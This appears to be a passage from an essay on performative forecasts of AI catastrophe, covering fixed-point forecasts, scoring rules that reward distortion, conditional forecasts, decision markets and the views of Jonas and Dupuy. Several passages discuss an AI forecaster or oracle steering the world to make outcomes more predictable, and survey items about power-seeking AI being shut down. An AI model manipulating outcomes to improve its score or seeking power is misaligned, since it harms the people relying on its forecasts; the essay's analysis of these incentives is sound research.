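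An upward slope can also produce several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts the chance of a bank run. With the reaction function they choose, 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points, but 60 is unstable. If the AI publishes 50 percent, the true chance is a little under 48, and repeated corrections move the forecast down towards 10. If it publishes 70, the true chance is nearly 72, and corrections move the forecast up towards 90. An honest forecaster can choose between 10 and 90, and that choice determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

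Having more than one correct forecast is probably a smaller worry for AI catastrophe than for banks. If publishing a higher forecast always lowers the risk, only one forecast can be correct. For two to be correct, the true risk must rise by as much as the published forecast does, so publishing 60 percent instead of 10 would have to make catastrophe 50 percentage points more likely. A higher forecast might raise the risk somewhat by making people afraid of losing a race, but an effect that large seems unlikely.

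Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, takes the problem of choice seriously because an AI forecaster that only answers questions, an "oracle", could steer the world by picking among correct answers. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, which leaves it nothing to pick. If readers narrow the set down and act on any part of it, the resulting probability must still lie inside the set, and every value in the set must be one that some such reading would bring about. Many sets may meet these conditions, so Heitzig takes the smallest, which he proves always exists. He also proposes a simpler version that uses intervals.

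In the first example, where the risk is 30 percent if nobody publishes anything, the interval version gives a range of 15 to 30 percent. If readers act on the top of the range, the risk falls to 15 percent, and if they act on the bottom, it falls to 22.5 percent. The risk stays within the range whichever figure they act on, so the forecast is correct. But the interval gives up much of the position's appeal, because a reader who wanted one number gets a range whose top is twice its bottom, even though a single forecast of 20 percent would also have been correct.

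### When the response has a threshold

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. One objection to Simon's proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so a theorem about quantities that vary smoothly doesn't strictly apply to an election. That matters less here, because the chance of a catastrophe can vary smoothly. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the broader objection that continuous reaction functions conflict with what we know of society and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that, in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

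The broader complaint is right about some responses. R will probably be fairly smooth if the response consists of thousands of separate decisions by companies, researchers and voters, but it may jump if the response is one government's decision on whether to impose a moratorium.

Suppose a government will act only if the published probability of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. The risk is 20 percent if it doesn't act and 2 percent if it does. If the forecast is below 10 percent, the government doesn't act and the true risk is 20 percent. If the forecast is 10 percent or more, the government acts and the true risk is 2 percent. No forecast is correct, and the least inaccurate, exactly 10 percent, is off by 8 percentage points. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a more extreme example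 about COVID-19. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents many infections, and without it they always occur. Every possible forecast is then wrong, which is known as the "prophet's dilemma".

Few governments have a cutoff this sharp, and a forecaster will seldom know exactly where it lies. Blurring the threshold makes R continuous again, so a correct forecast must exist. If *a* is the chance that the government acts, the true risk is 20 − 18*a* percent. Suppose *a* rises from 0 to 1 as the published forecast passes through a narrow range around 10 percent. The correct forecast must then also be close to 10 percent, and the true risk is 10 percent when *a* = 10/18, or about 56 percent. The only correct forecast therefore leaves the government slightly more likely than not to act.

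This is more useful when *a* rises over a wider range of published figures. If *a* goes from 0 to 1 between 9.9 and 10.1 percent, raising the published figure by a twentieth of a point lowers the true risk by 4.5 points, and nobody forecasts AI catastrophe that precisely. If the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, the correct forecast is about 10.4 percent and a small error does little harm. The theorem's conclusion therefore still holds when the forecaster is uncertain about the threshold, because they can publish a number and still believe it. Oesterheld and colleagues allow for this by averaging over whatever the forecaster doesn't know.

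In either case the accurate forecast is worse for the world than an inaccurate one. Publishing it leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, while publishing 20 percent would make the government act and cut the risk to 2 percent. The forecast of 20 percent would then be 18 points too high, but the risk would be one-fifth as large. Whether anyone should exaggerate on purpose is a separate question, because the answer depends on how it would affect the forecaster's credibility. The government in this example needs to know that the risk is 20 percent if it does nothing and 2 percent if it acts, and it can't learn either figure from a forecast of 10 percent.

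Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasts can be right on average, a weaker form of accuracy, even if R jumps. Such jumps can arise when people act on thresholds, which is common. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra attention to pupils whose predicted outcomes fall below some cutoff. In Perdomo's example, the true probability is one point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any forecast over 50. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average.

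The same method works for the government with a sharp threshold. The forecaster would choose at random, publishing 10 percent with a probability of about 56 percent and just under 10 percent otherwise. The published number would always be about 10 percent, and across many such draws the catastrophe would happen about 10 percent of the time. But on each occasion the true risk would be either 2 or 20 percent, depending on the draw. Perdomo himself warns that predictions can pass such tests of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

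His theorem also shows how to find these forecasts without knowing R. The forecaster repeatedly publishes a forecast, observes the outcome and adjusts the forecasting rule, then picks at random one of the rules used along the way. With good methods, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. A school district with thousands of pupils can collect enough observations to do this, but a forecaster of human extinction can't.

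### Why scoring rewards distortion

So far we have assumed that the forecaster wants to publish the correct number. People who judge forecasts usually try to ensure this with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The most familiar is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is fixed, forecasting that probability gives the lowest expected score.

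That guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. When it does, the expected loss is

(P − R(P))² + R(P) × (1 − R(P))

The first part is the forecast's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the true probability is 50 percent. Ordinarily the forecaster can't change the second part. Here the forecast changes R(P), so the forecaster can accept some error to make the event easier to predict. In the first example, where R(P) = 0.30 − 0.5P, the expected loss is 0.3 − 1.1P + 2P², which is lowest at P = 27.5 percent.

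| Published forecast | True risk afterwards | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1744 | 0.1800 |
| 20% (correct) | 20% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 27.5% (best score) | 16.25% | 0.0127 | 0.1361 | 0.1488 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.1500 |

The best-scoring forecast overstates the true risk by more than 11 percentage points. Even a forecaster who ignores the public's reaction and publishes 30 percent expects a better score than one who publishes the true risk.

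Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there is a world with a single correct forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a correct one, unless it is an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent. With the Brier score, a small move away from the correct forecast adds only a tiny penalty because the error is squared, while the gain in predictability starts immediately. This penalty and the gain balance at the correct forecast only if publication has no effect there or the true probability is 50 percent.

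They also put a limit on the distortion. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the steepness of R multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50 percent. In the example that is 0.5 × 22.5, or 11.25 points, which equals the gap in the table. In 948 simulated worlds with five possible outcomes each, the average distance (the square root of the summed squared errors) between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The reaction functions in those worlds were random, so the figure indicates that the problem can be large but is little evidence of how large it is for AI.

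In the first example, the distortion makes the world safer because the risk is below one half, where a less likely catastrophe is also a more predictable one. A forecaster who thinks catastrophe is likely has the opposite incentive. Suppose R(P) = 0.90 − 0.2P. The correct forecast is 75 percent, but the best score comes from publishing about 71 percent, which calms people slightly and raises the true risk to nearly 76 percent. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, states the worst case for a powerful AI trained to predict well: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

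Separate forecasts for separate actions don't automatically remove the incentive to lie. Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm, as do Boeken and colleagues. A decision-maker can choose between two actions, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with a 25 percent chance. An honest forecaster recommends the first and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A dishonest forecaster says the first action has only a 20 percent chance. The decision-maker then takes the second action, so the lie is never tested. The forecaster's 25 percent forecast for the second action is accurate, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19.

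Researchers have proposed several repairs, but most suit AI catastrophe poorly. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for an event with two outcomes, if R isn't too steep, some scoring rule makes the highest-scoring forecast as close to correct as desired. But the rule's stakes must vary enormously with the forecast. In their example, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. With three outcomes, such as extinction, a lesser disaster and neither, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

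Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete by giving each one their own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster who pushes the decision-maker towards a more predictable action gains nothing, because the event becomes equally easy for the others to predict. Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives truthful forecasts about it. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

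Boeken and colleagues take the most direct approach. They estimate the second part of the loss, which causes the problem, and subtract it so that only the error remains. This works even with few observations, but it needs at least two outcomes produced under the same conditions, because the formula divides by the number of outcomes minus one.

Another approach is to stop forecasters from considering their own influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, fitting the world as it is, from *steering*, changing it to make it easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to reward only learning. The forecaster chooses each new forecast to fit the world that the last one produced, and if the forecasts settle, they settle on a correct one. In the first example, the forecasts go from 30 to 15 to 22.5 and eventually settle at 20. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that a prediction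 market comes close to a correct forecast if each trader is too small to move the price much.

That last result is encouraging for forecasts of AI incidents, lawsuits or new regulations, where the market can pay out and traders can try again. It doesn't apply to extinction, because no trader would be alive to collect a payout. Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another, as the 2022 tournament did, gives them no reason to influence the outcome, but also no direct reason to forecast it accurately. For the probability of extinction, the number that matters most, readers have to rely on the forecaster's honesty and on the forecaster's guess about how readers will react.

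## The case for separate probabilities for separate responses

A forecaster who publishes a separate probability for each possible response doesn't have to guess how readers will react. The forecaster can tell the government with the 10 percent threshold that the risk is 20 percent if it doesn't act and 2 percent if it does. Because 20 percent is above its threshold, the government acts, and the risk falls to 2 percent. Both figures were true before publication and remain true afterwards. The government also learns that acting lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which it can weigh against the drawbacks of acting.

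The single all-things-considered forecast is a weighted average of the separate ones:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(catastrophe | response) × P(response)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up over all possible responses, which must not overlap and must leave nothing out. If the government has a 10 in 18 chance of acting, the average is 2 × 10/18 + 20 × 8/18, or 10 percent, which is the fixed point from before. Hudson explains that publishing the two figures separately helps because a forecast changes the outcome through people's reaction to it, so a forecast that already specifies the reaction can't change the outcome.

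The formula also separates disagreements about AI from disagreements about politics. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the government doesn't act and 2 percent if it does, but one gives the government a 90 percent chance of acting and the other gives it 10 percent. Their single forecasts would be 3.8 and 18.2 percent, and a reader would think they disagreed about the technology. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that hidden differences like this explain some of the gap between published estimates of AI risk, though the studies of 2022 and 2023 suggest that they explain only a little of it.

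According to the same essay, separate forecasts would free scientists from having to choose between a warning and a prediction. The essay's example is climate scientists, who tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers, perhaps because they fear that a forecast that accounted for society's efforts would calm the worry that drives those efforts. With two numbers, they could publish the warning and the prediction together, and both could be accurate.

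### Forecasts of AI risk with and without safeguards

The clearest example so far concerns epidemics. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots, would affect the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if LLMs gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the experts' forecasts fell back close to the baseline if there were also safeguards, including mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections built into the models. By these figures, the safeguards would lower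 the risk in a single year by about 1.2 percentage points, saving at least 1,200 lives in expectation. They may already be needed, since later tests indicated that LLMs had reached some of these abilities.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers far more dangers in less detail. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise their own. The 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk over the next five years. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With "pragmatic mitigations", all 24 stayed above 5 percent, and five were still above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and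 unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

A government can use this to see where moderate measures probably won't be enough, but not which measure does the most good, because the scenario combines them. The study also provides little information about extinction, since one severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses.

Forecasts for particular policies are rarer and come from fewer people. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. They estimated how possible US policies and agreements between AI companies would change events by 2030. In a comparison involving hardware policies, for example, they put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI at 51 percent in one case and 68 percent in the other. Only five or six people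 answered a typical question, and Metaculus warned against treating the results as authoritative.

### What counts as no response

Companies already employ safety researchers and some governments already regulate AI, so "if nobody responds" doesn't describe the present. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that adapted the extinction question from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded". The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. The added word may have raised the estimates, but the self-selected audience, the different answer format and more than two years of AI progress may have done so too. It is also unclear what "unimpeded" rules out, since one person may have imagined companies with no safety teams while another may have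 imagined today's laws staying as they are.

A forecaster can deal with this by describing the baseline in enough detail for a stranger to check it, such as "no binding limits on AI training beyond those in force on 1 January 2027, and safety research keeping its present share of company budgets". The apparent value of a policy depends on these details. Suppose the risk is 25 percent if all safety work stops today, 18 percent if present efforts continue, and 10 percent under a treaty. The treaty lowers the risk by 15 percentage points from the first baseline and by 8 from the second. A government deciding whether to sign needs the 8-point figure, because nobody is proposing to stop all safety work, but a campaigner will be tempted to quote the 15.

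Even a precisely defined baseline of no response becomes implausible over a long enough period. If AI systems had caused several disasters by 2040, at least one government would very likely have passed a new law, so the most likely explanation for no new laws by then is that there were no disasters. A forecaster who assumes no response may therefore also be assuming, without noticing, that the technology is safer.

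### What a response reveals about the danger

This problem can make a good policy look harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous. Without a strong response, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if the danger is high and 4 percent if it is low. A strong response halves these risks to 20 percent and 2 percent. Governments can partly see how dangerous AI is, so they respond strongly in 80 percent of high-danger worlds but only 20 percent of low-danger ones.

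| Case | Chance that the danger is high | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond | 80% | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4% |
| Governments don't respond | 20% | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2% |
| Someone imposes the response, whatever the danger | 50% | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11% |
| Someone blocks the response, whatever the danger | 50% | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 4 = 22% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would publish a 16.4 percent risk of catastrophe given a response and 11.2 percent given none. Responding actually lowers the risk by 11 points, but a government comparing the two forecasts might conclude that it raises the risk by 5. The forecast is higher given a response because a response is a sign that the danger is probably high.

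In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight found the same ambiguity in a real forecast. In 2022 a market put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it didn't. The zone might have led to war by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into combat. But declaring it might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and so likely to escalate in other ways. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the general point that the chance of A if you *observe* B need not equal the chance of A if you *do* B.

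One remedy is to specify the level of danger before asking about the response. In the example, the forecaster would publish four probabilities: 40% without the response and 20% with it if danger is high, and 4% and 2% if danger is low. These would show that the response halves the risk at either level. The epidemic study similarly specified what LLMs could do before asking about safeguards.

Dynomight warns that a forecaster must hold fixed everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision itself affects. Suppose a law works by stopping companies from building AI that can copy itself. A forecaster who compares the risk with and without the law, assuming in both cases that such AI exists, will miss most of the law's benefit.

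It may be simpler to ask directly about an intervention: "What would the risk be if governments imposed this policy for reasons that had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is?" In the example, the answers are 11 percent with the policy and 22 percent without it, which is what a government deciding on the policy needs. But these figures should not be used in the formula for the all-things-considered forecast. The chance of a response is 50 percent, so averaging them gives 16.5 percent, while the true overall risk is 13.8 percent, the average of 16.4 and 11.2. The 16.5 percent figure is too high because governments tend to respond where a response does the most good. A forecaster serving both a government and the public may therefore need to publish both pairs of numbers and explain the difference.

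### Conditional trees and warning shots

The most detailed attempt to collect conditional forecasts of AI extinction, *Conditional Trees* (2024), shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of number. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then for earlier events that would change that probability. A conditional tree diagrams these events, with the chance of each and the revised risk at the end of each branch.

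The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each one, and McCaslin and colleagues used these answers and other rankings to choose questions for a longer survey. The same eight superforecasters took that survey, and 11 experts each answered a random selection of its questions. The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.25 percent, and the experts' was 17 percent.

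McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. An event scores well if it is reasonably likely and would change the person's estimate a lot.

| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Extinction estimate multiplied by | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response doesn't noticeably help, by 2050 | Superforecasters | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
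| AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | Superforecasters | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| The same event | Experts | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| No AI is both highly capable and apparently aligned, by 2070 | Experts | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |
| Heavy AI spending, alignment judged very hard and too little political attention to safety, by 2070 | Experts | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
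| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Experts | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% |

Two of these events include a failure to respond, so both groups treated society's response as important, at least in combination with other bad news. But the figures depend on few people's answers. The 13 in the table comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would have raised their probability from 0.1 to 10 percent. The average for the other seven would not have changed. Only four to six experts answered each question, and within each group no question scored significantly higher than another. Still, among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

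The experts reacted surprisingly to "warning shots", meaning harmful or alarming incidents that stop short of catastrophe. Their average multipliers imply that an AI shut down for seeking power would raise their estimate of extinction from 17 to about 24 percent, and that the absence of any such incident by 2050 would lower it to about 10 percent. One might instead expect such an incident to save lives by frightening governments into action.

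The experts could have given these numbers without thinking that warning shots were harmful, because McCaslin and colleagues allowed any statistical link between events and didn't ask whether one caused the other. If an AI seeks power in 2045, that is evidence that AI is the dangerous kind. This evidence can raise the probability of catastrophe by more than the alarm lowers it, as in the example with 16.4 and 11.2 percent.

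When a reader raised the puzzle of the AI systems that restrict people's lives, the Forecasting Research Institute noted the tiny sample and suggested that this kind of incident might not provoke a useful reaction, or might be especially hard to recover from. It also reported a contrary result from its 2023 adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same kind of experts. The concerned group in that study expected a lower risk of catastrophe after a series of escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they thought people would respond. So the direction of the effect may depend on the kind of warning.

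The scores have the same limitation when the event is a policy. A platform question about restricting computing power for AI removed only 0.13 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. They may have thought such restrictions would achieve little. But a policy that greatly reduces the risk can also score near zero if governments adopt it mainly in dangerous worlds, because its adoption is then also evidence of danger, which offsets the reduction in risk.

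McCaslin and colleagues later had seven of the superforecasters apply the averaging formula to combinations of four events, including the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Each person estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations and the extinction risk under it, then saw the overall risk their answers implied. The group's average risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Two people had raised their overall estimates since the main survey, one of them from 1 to 4.2 percent, which lifted the average to 0.94 percent. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether recent events or the exercise itself had changed their minds. The same exercise would be more useful to policymakers with treaties, licensing laws and pauses in place of disasters.

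### Decision markets

Economists have tried to get honest conditional forecasts by paying for them. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20 percent. In a *decision market*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, each option open to the decision-maker has its own market, and traders get their money back in the markets for options not chosen. Hanson calls government by this method "futarchy".

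An experiment based on one of Dynomight's thought experiments shows how the prices can mislead. Coin A had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders would learn which kind B was a day before the markets closed. The organiser would then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Before the announcement, traders bid B's price far above A's, although A was more likely to land heads. This was sensible, because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back, so a bet on B would count only if it was going to win.

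Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but attributes it to new information that arrives after the market sets a price and that the decision is then based on. He would hold the market just before the decision and let people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in it. In the example of the two danger levels, the traders would then know as much about the danger as the governments do, and prices would reflect that the response halves the risk. If the date of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option. That could work for a company choosing a chief executive, but it is harder for AI because officials may be relying on secret intelligence that they can't trade on.

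Good timing doesn't remove every reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market thinks likelier to finish on time. The market gives A a 60 percent chance and B 80 percent. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 percent. Traders earn money by making a price more accurate, so this expert can profit only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore pretends that B is incompetent and pushes B's price below 70, which gets A hired. The expert loses no money by lying about B because bets on an option not taken are void, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains.

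Chen and colleagues prove that a market can strictly reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option must earn the same, so neither has a reason to reveal what they think of it. The market can make honesty pay by giving every option some chance and dividing each payment by the probability of the option chosen. Forecasts about an option with a 1 percent chance then pay 100 times as much if it is chosen, so their average payment is the same as if it were always chosen.

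The decision doesn't have to be random very often. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are void and the decision-maker chooses freely. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides. A proposal in the discussion of *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* is to randomize only one time in a thousand, with stakes a thousand times as large.

When a decision could greatly change the risk of AI catastrophe, even a small chance of making it at random is too dangerous. Suppose a government knew that the risk of extinction was 20 percent without a moratorium and 2 percent with one. Keeping a 1 percent chance of rejecting the moratorium at random would add 0.18 percentage points of risk, or about 14 million deaths in expectation. No government should accept that in exchange for better forecasts. A government could reasonably randomise smaller choices, such as which AI companies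 to inspect this year.

Close votes can substitute for random decisions. Hanson has suggested markets in which bets count only if an election is nearly tied, since the result is then almost random. Similar markets could cover a parliament's vote on an AI law, though a law that passes by one vote may be weaker in practice than one with broad support.

Other schemes avoid randomness. In Hudson's, forecasters compete, but they must all know the true probabilities. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a decision-maker can instead ask a single expert which action to take, and reward the expert so that an honest recommendation earns the highest reward. The government then gets good advice but no probabilities to publish.

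### Forecasts whose condition never comes true

If no government imposes a moratorium, nobody will find out whether a forecast of "2 percent with a moratorium" was right. A forecaster who publishes a separate probability for each of five responses will have at least four that no outcome can test. Critics can fairly say that this makes it easy to claim large benefits for policies that will never pass.

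Some errors show up before the outcome is known. The overall forecast must lie between the highest and lowest conditional forecasts, so someone who says 20 percent without action, 2 percent with it and 25 percent overall has made a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues checked survey answers for a similar inconsistency and prompted respondents to revise them. These checks can't detect forecasts that are consistent but wrong.

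Testing forecasters' accuracy requires questions that will be settled whatever the government decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences of each option. This also lets the decision-maker simply choose the best option. For a law requiring safeguards on AI models, a stand-in might be how often independent testers get around those safeguards in a trial.

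A study of laboratory skills comes close to this. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to LLMs helps people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the result. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together. They also said that the likelihood would double if a future trial found that LLMs made people five times as successful. The trial tested the forecasts about laboratory skill, but estimating how that skill affects the risk of an outbreak still depends on judgement.

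Another idea is a market that settles itself by paying traders according to one another's forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets elicit truthful forecasts only if traders have a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had the same information. Forecasters of AI extinction don't seem to have one, since the sceptics and the concerned experts of 2023 still disagreed widely after weeks of sharing their evidence.

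### When publication changes the conditional risk

A conditional forecast can still defeat itself if the condition doesn't fully describe the response. "If governments sign a treaty" covers both a treaty with surprise inspections and one with no inspections at all. Suppose the risk is 2 percent under the strict treaty and 8 percent under the weak one, and the forecaster publishes 2 percent because negotiators are working on the strict version. Some negotiators may then decide that any treaty will make the world safe and give up the inspections to get it signed sooner. The forecast for "a treaty" would then be wrong because negotiators reacted to it. *Price as Focal Point* argues that political elites respond much more strongly to published probabilities than ordinary voters do, which would make this kind of error more likely, since elites write the treaties.

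Specifying the inspections in the condition solves most of this. If publication still has some effect, the forecaster can look for a fixed point within each condition, as they would for a single forecast. The error should be smaller, because the forecaster has to guess only how publication affects the treaty's quality, not whether there will be a treaty.

Publication can also change a conditional forecast by changing which worlds get a response. In the example with two danger levels, suppose a published warning raises the chance that governments respond from 80 to 95 percent in high-danger worlds and from 20 to 60 percent in low-danger ones. A larger share of responses now occurs in low-danger worlds, so the risk given a response falls from 16.4 to 13.0 percent. The risk given no response also falls, from 11.2 to 8.0 percent. Both published forecasts are now wrong, even though the technology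 is no safer and the response is no more effective. The forecasts for an imposed and a blocked response are still 11 and 22 percent, because they don't depend on which worlds governments choose to respond in.

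## The case for predicting disaster in order to prevent it

Forecasters who publish probabilities want them to be correct, but someone who predicts disaster in order to prevent it hopes to be wrong. Defenders of such predictions therefore treat them as actions and judge them by what they prevent. The example of the government with the 10 percent threshold illustrates the appeal of this view, because an exaggerated forecast would have left the world safer than the correct one did.

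### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave this view its best-known defence in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that technology can now do lasting harm to all of humanity, and that nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know which inventions will do so. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* that this argument rests on the axiom that no one may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Jonas drew from it the practical rule that a gloomy prophecy should take priority over a hopeful one when the two conflict.

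Jonas's "heuristics of fear" is a method of using fear to discover what people value. People recognise what they don't want much sooner than what they want, so picturing a ruined future teaches them what they would hate to lose. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* did this for Jonas. People fear a violent death instinctively, but hardly anyone is moved by the fate of strangers a century from now. Jonas therefore proposed a duty to imagine the distant disaster and a duty to let the thought of it affect one's feelings.

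Jonas's rule doesn't require anyone to say anything false. It concerns which forecasts to act on, so a government that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent can follow it and still report 5 percent. Jonas wrote that imagined disasters serve as illustrations, not proofs, so they needn't be likely. He also asked people to judge alarmists fairly afterwards. Alarmists speak to avert the doom, so he thought mocking them when things turn out well would be "the height of injustice", and that having been wrong "may be their merit". But an alarm can also be wrong because there was never any danger.

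The rule gives little guidance when every option risks disaster, as many people think is the case with AI. A company that races to build AI may lose control of it, but political leaders fear that pausing may hand the technology to a dictatorship that then never loses power, which would threaten what Jonas called the essence of humanity. His axiom forbids gambling on either outcome, but every available policy gambles on at least one. To choose a policy, a government has to judge which disaster is more likely, and Jonas devised the rule because such judgments are so hard to make.

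### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy shares Jonas's aim and adds an explanation of why people ignore prophets of doom. He argued at Stanford in 2005 that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it, so ignorance is not the main obstacle. Before August 1914, war with Germany seemed to the philosopher Henri Bergson "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) cites the researcher David Fleming's related observation that a community tends to recognise a danger only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist.

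Dupuy blames the ordinary picture of time, which he calls "occurring time". In this picture the future is a tree of branches, and none of them is real until events reach it. A catastrophe is only one branch, so people feel they will probably end up on another. Announcing it is a warning about that branch, much as a traffic report steers drivers away from the jam it describes. If people prevent the catastrophe, it never becomes real to them, and the effort looks wasted.

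Dupuy proposes replacing this with "projected time", in which there is one future and it is fixed. People react to what they expect, and their reactions produce the future they expected. The predictor's job is to find a future that people will bring about when they react to the prediction of it. This is a philosophical version of the fixed point of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, in which the planners looked for an image of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to bring about.

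Dupuy wants to coordinate people in the same way around a future they dread. He acknowledges that if the image of the catastrophe is frightening enough, people will prevent it, and then it was never the fixed future. His solution is to add the words "barring an accident". People must see the catastrophe as part of the future, and their fear will prevent it unless deterrence fails, which has a very small probability, ε. He claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε. If ε were zero, there would be no catastrophe in the future to frighten anyone.

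### Whether the argument holds together

Suppose the reaction function is R(P) = 0.30 − 0.29P, where P is the announced risk and R(P) is the true risk that results. Announcing certain doom then reduces the true risk to 1 percent, which is Dupuy's ε, so the announcement is 99 percentage points too high. But the risk is that low only because people believed the announcement. If the prophet announced 1 percent instead, few people would be alarmed and the risk would be nearly 30 percent. The only forecast that would be correct once announced is about 23 percent.

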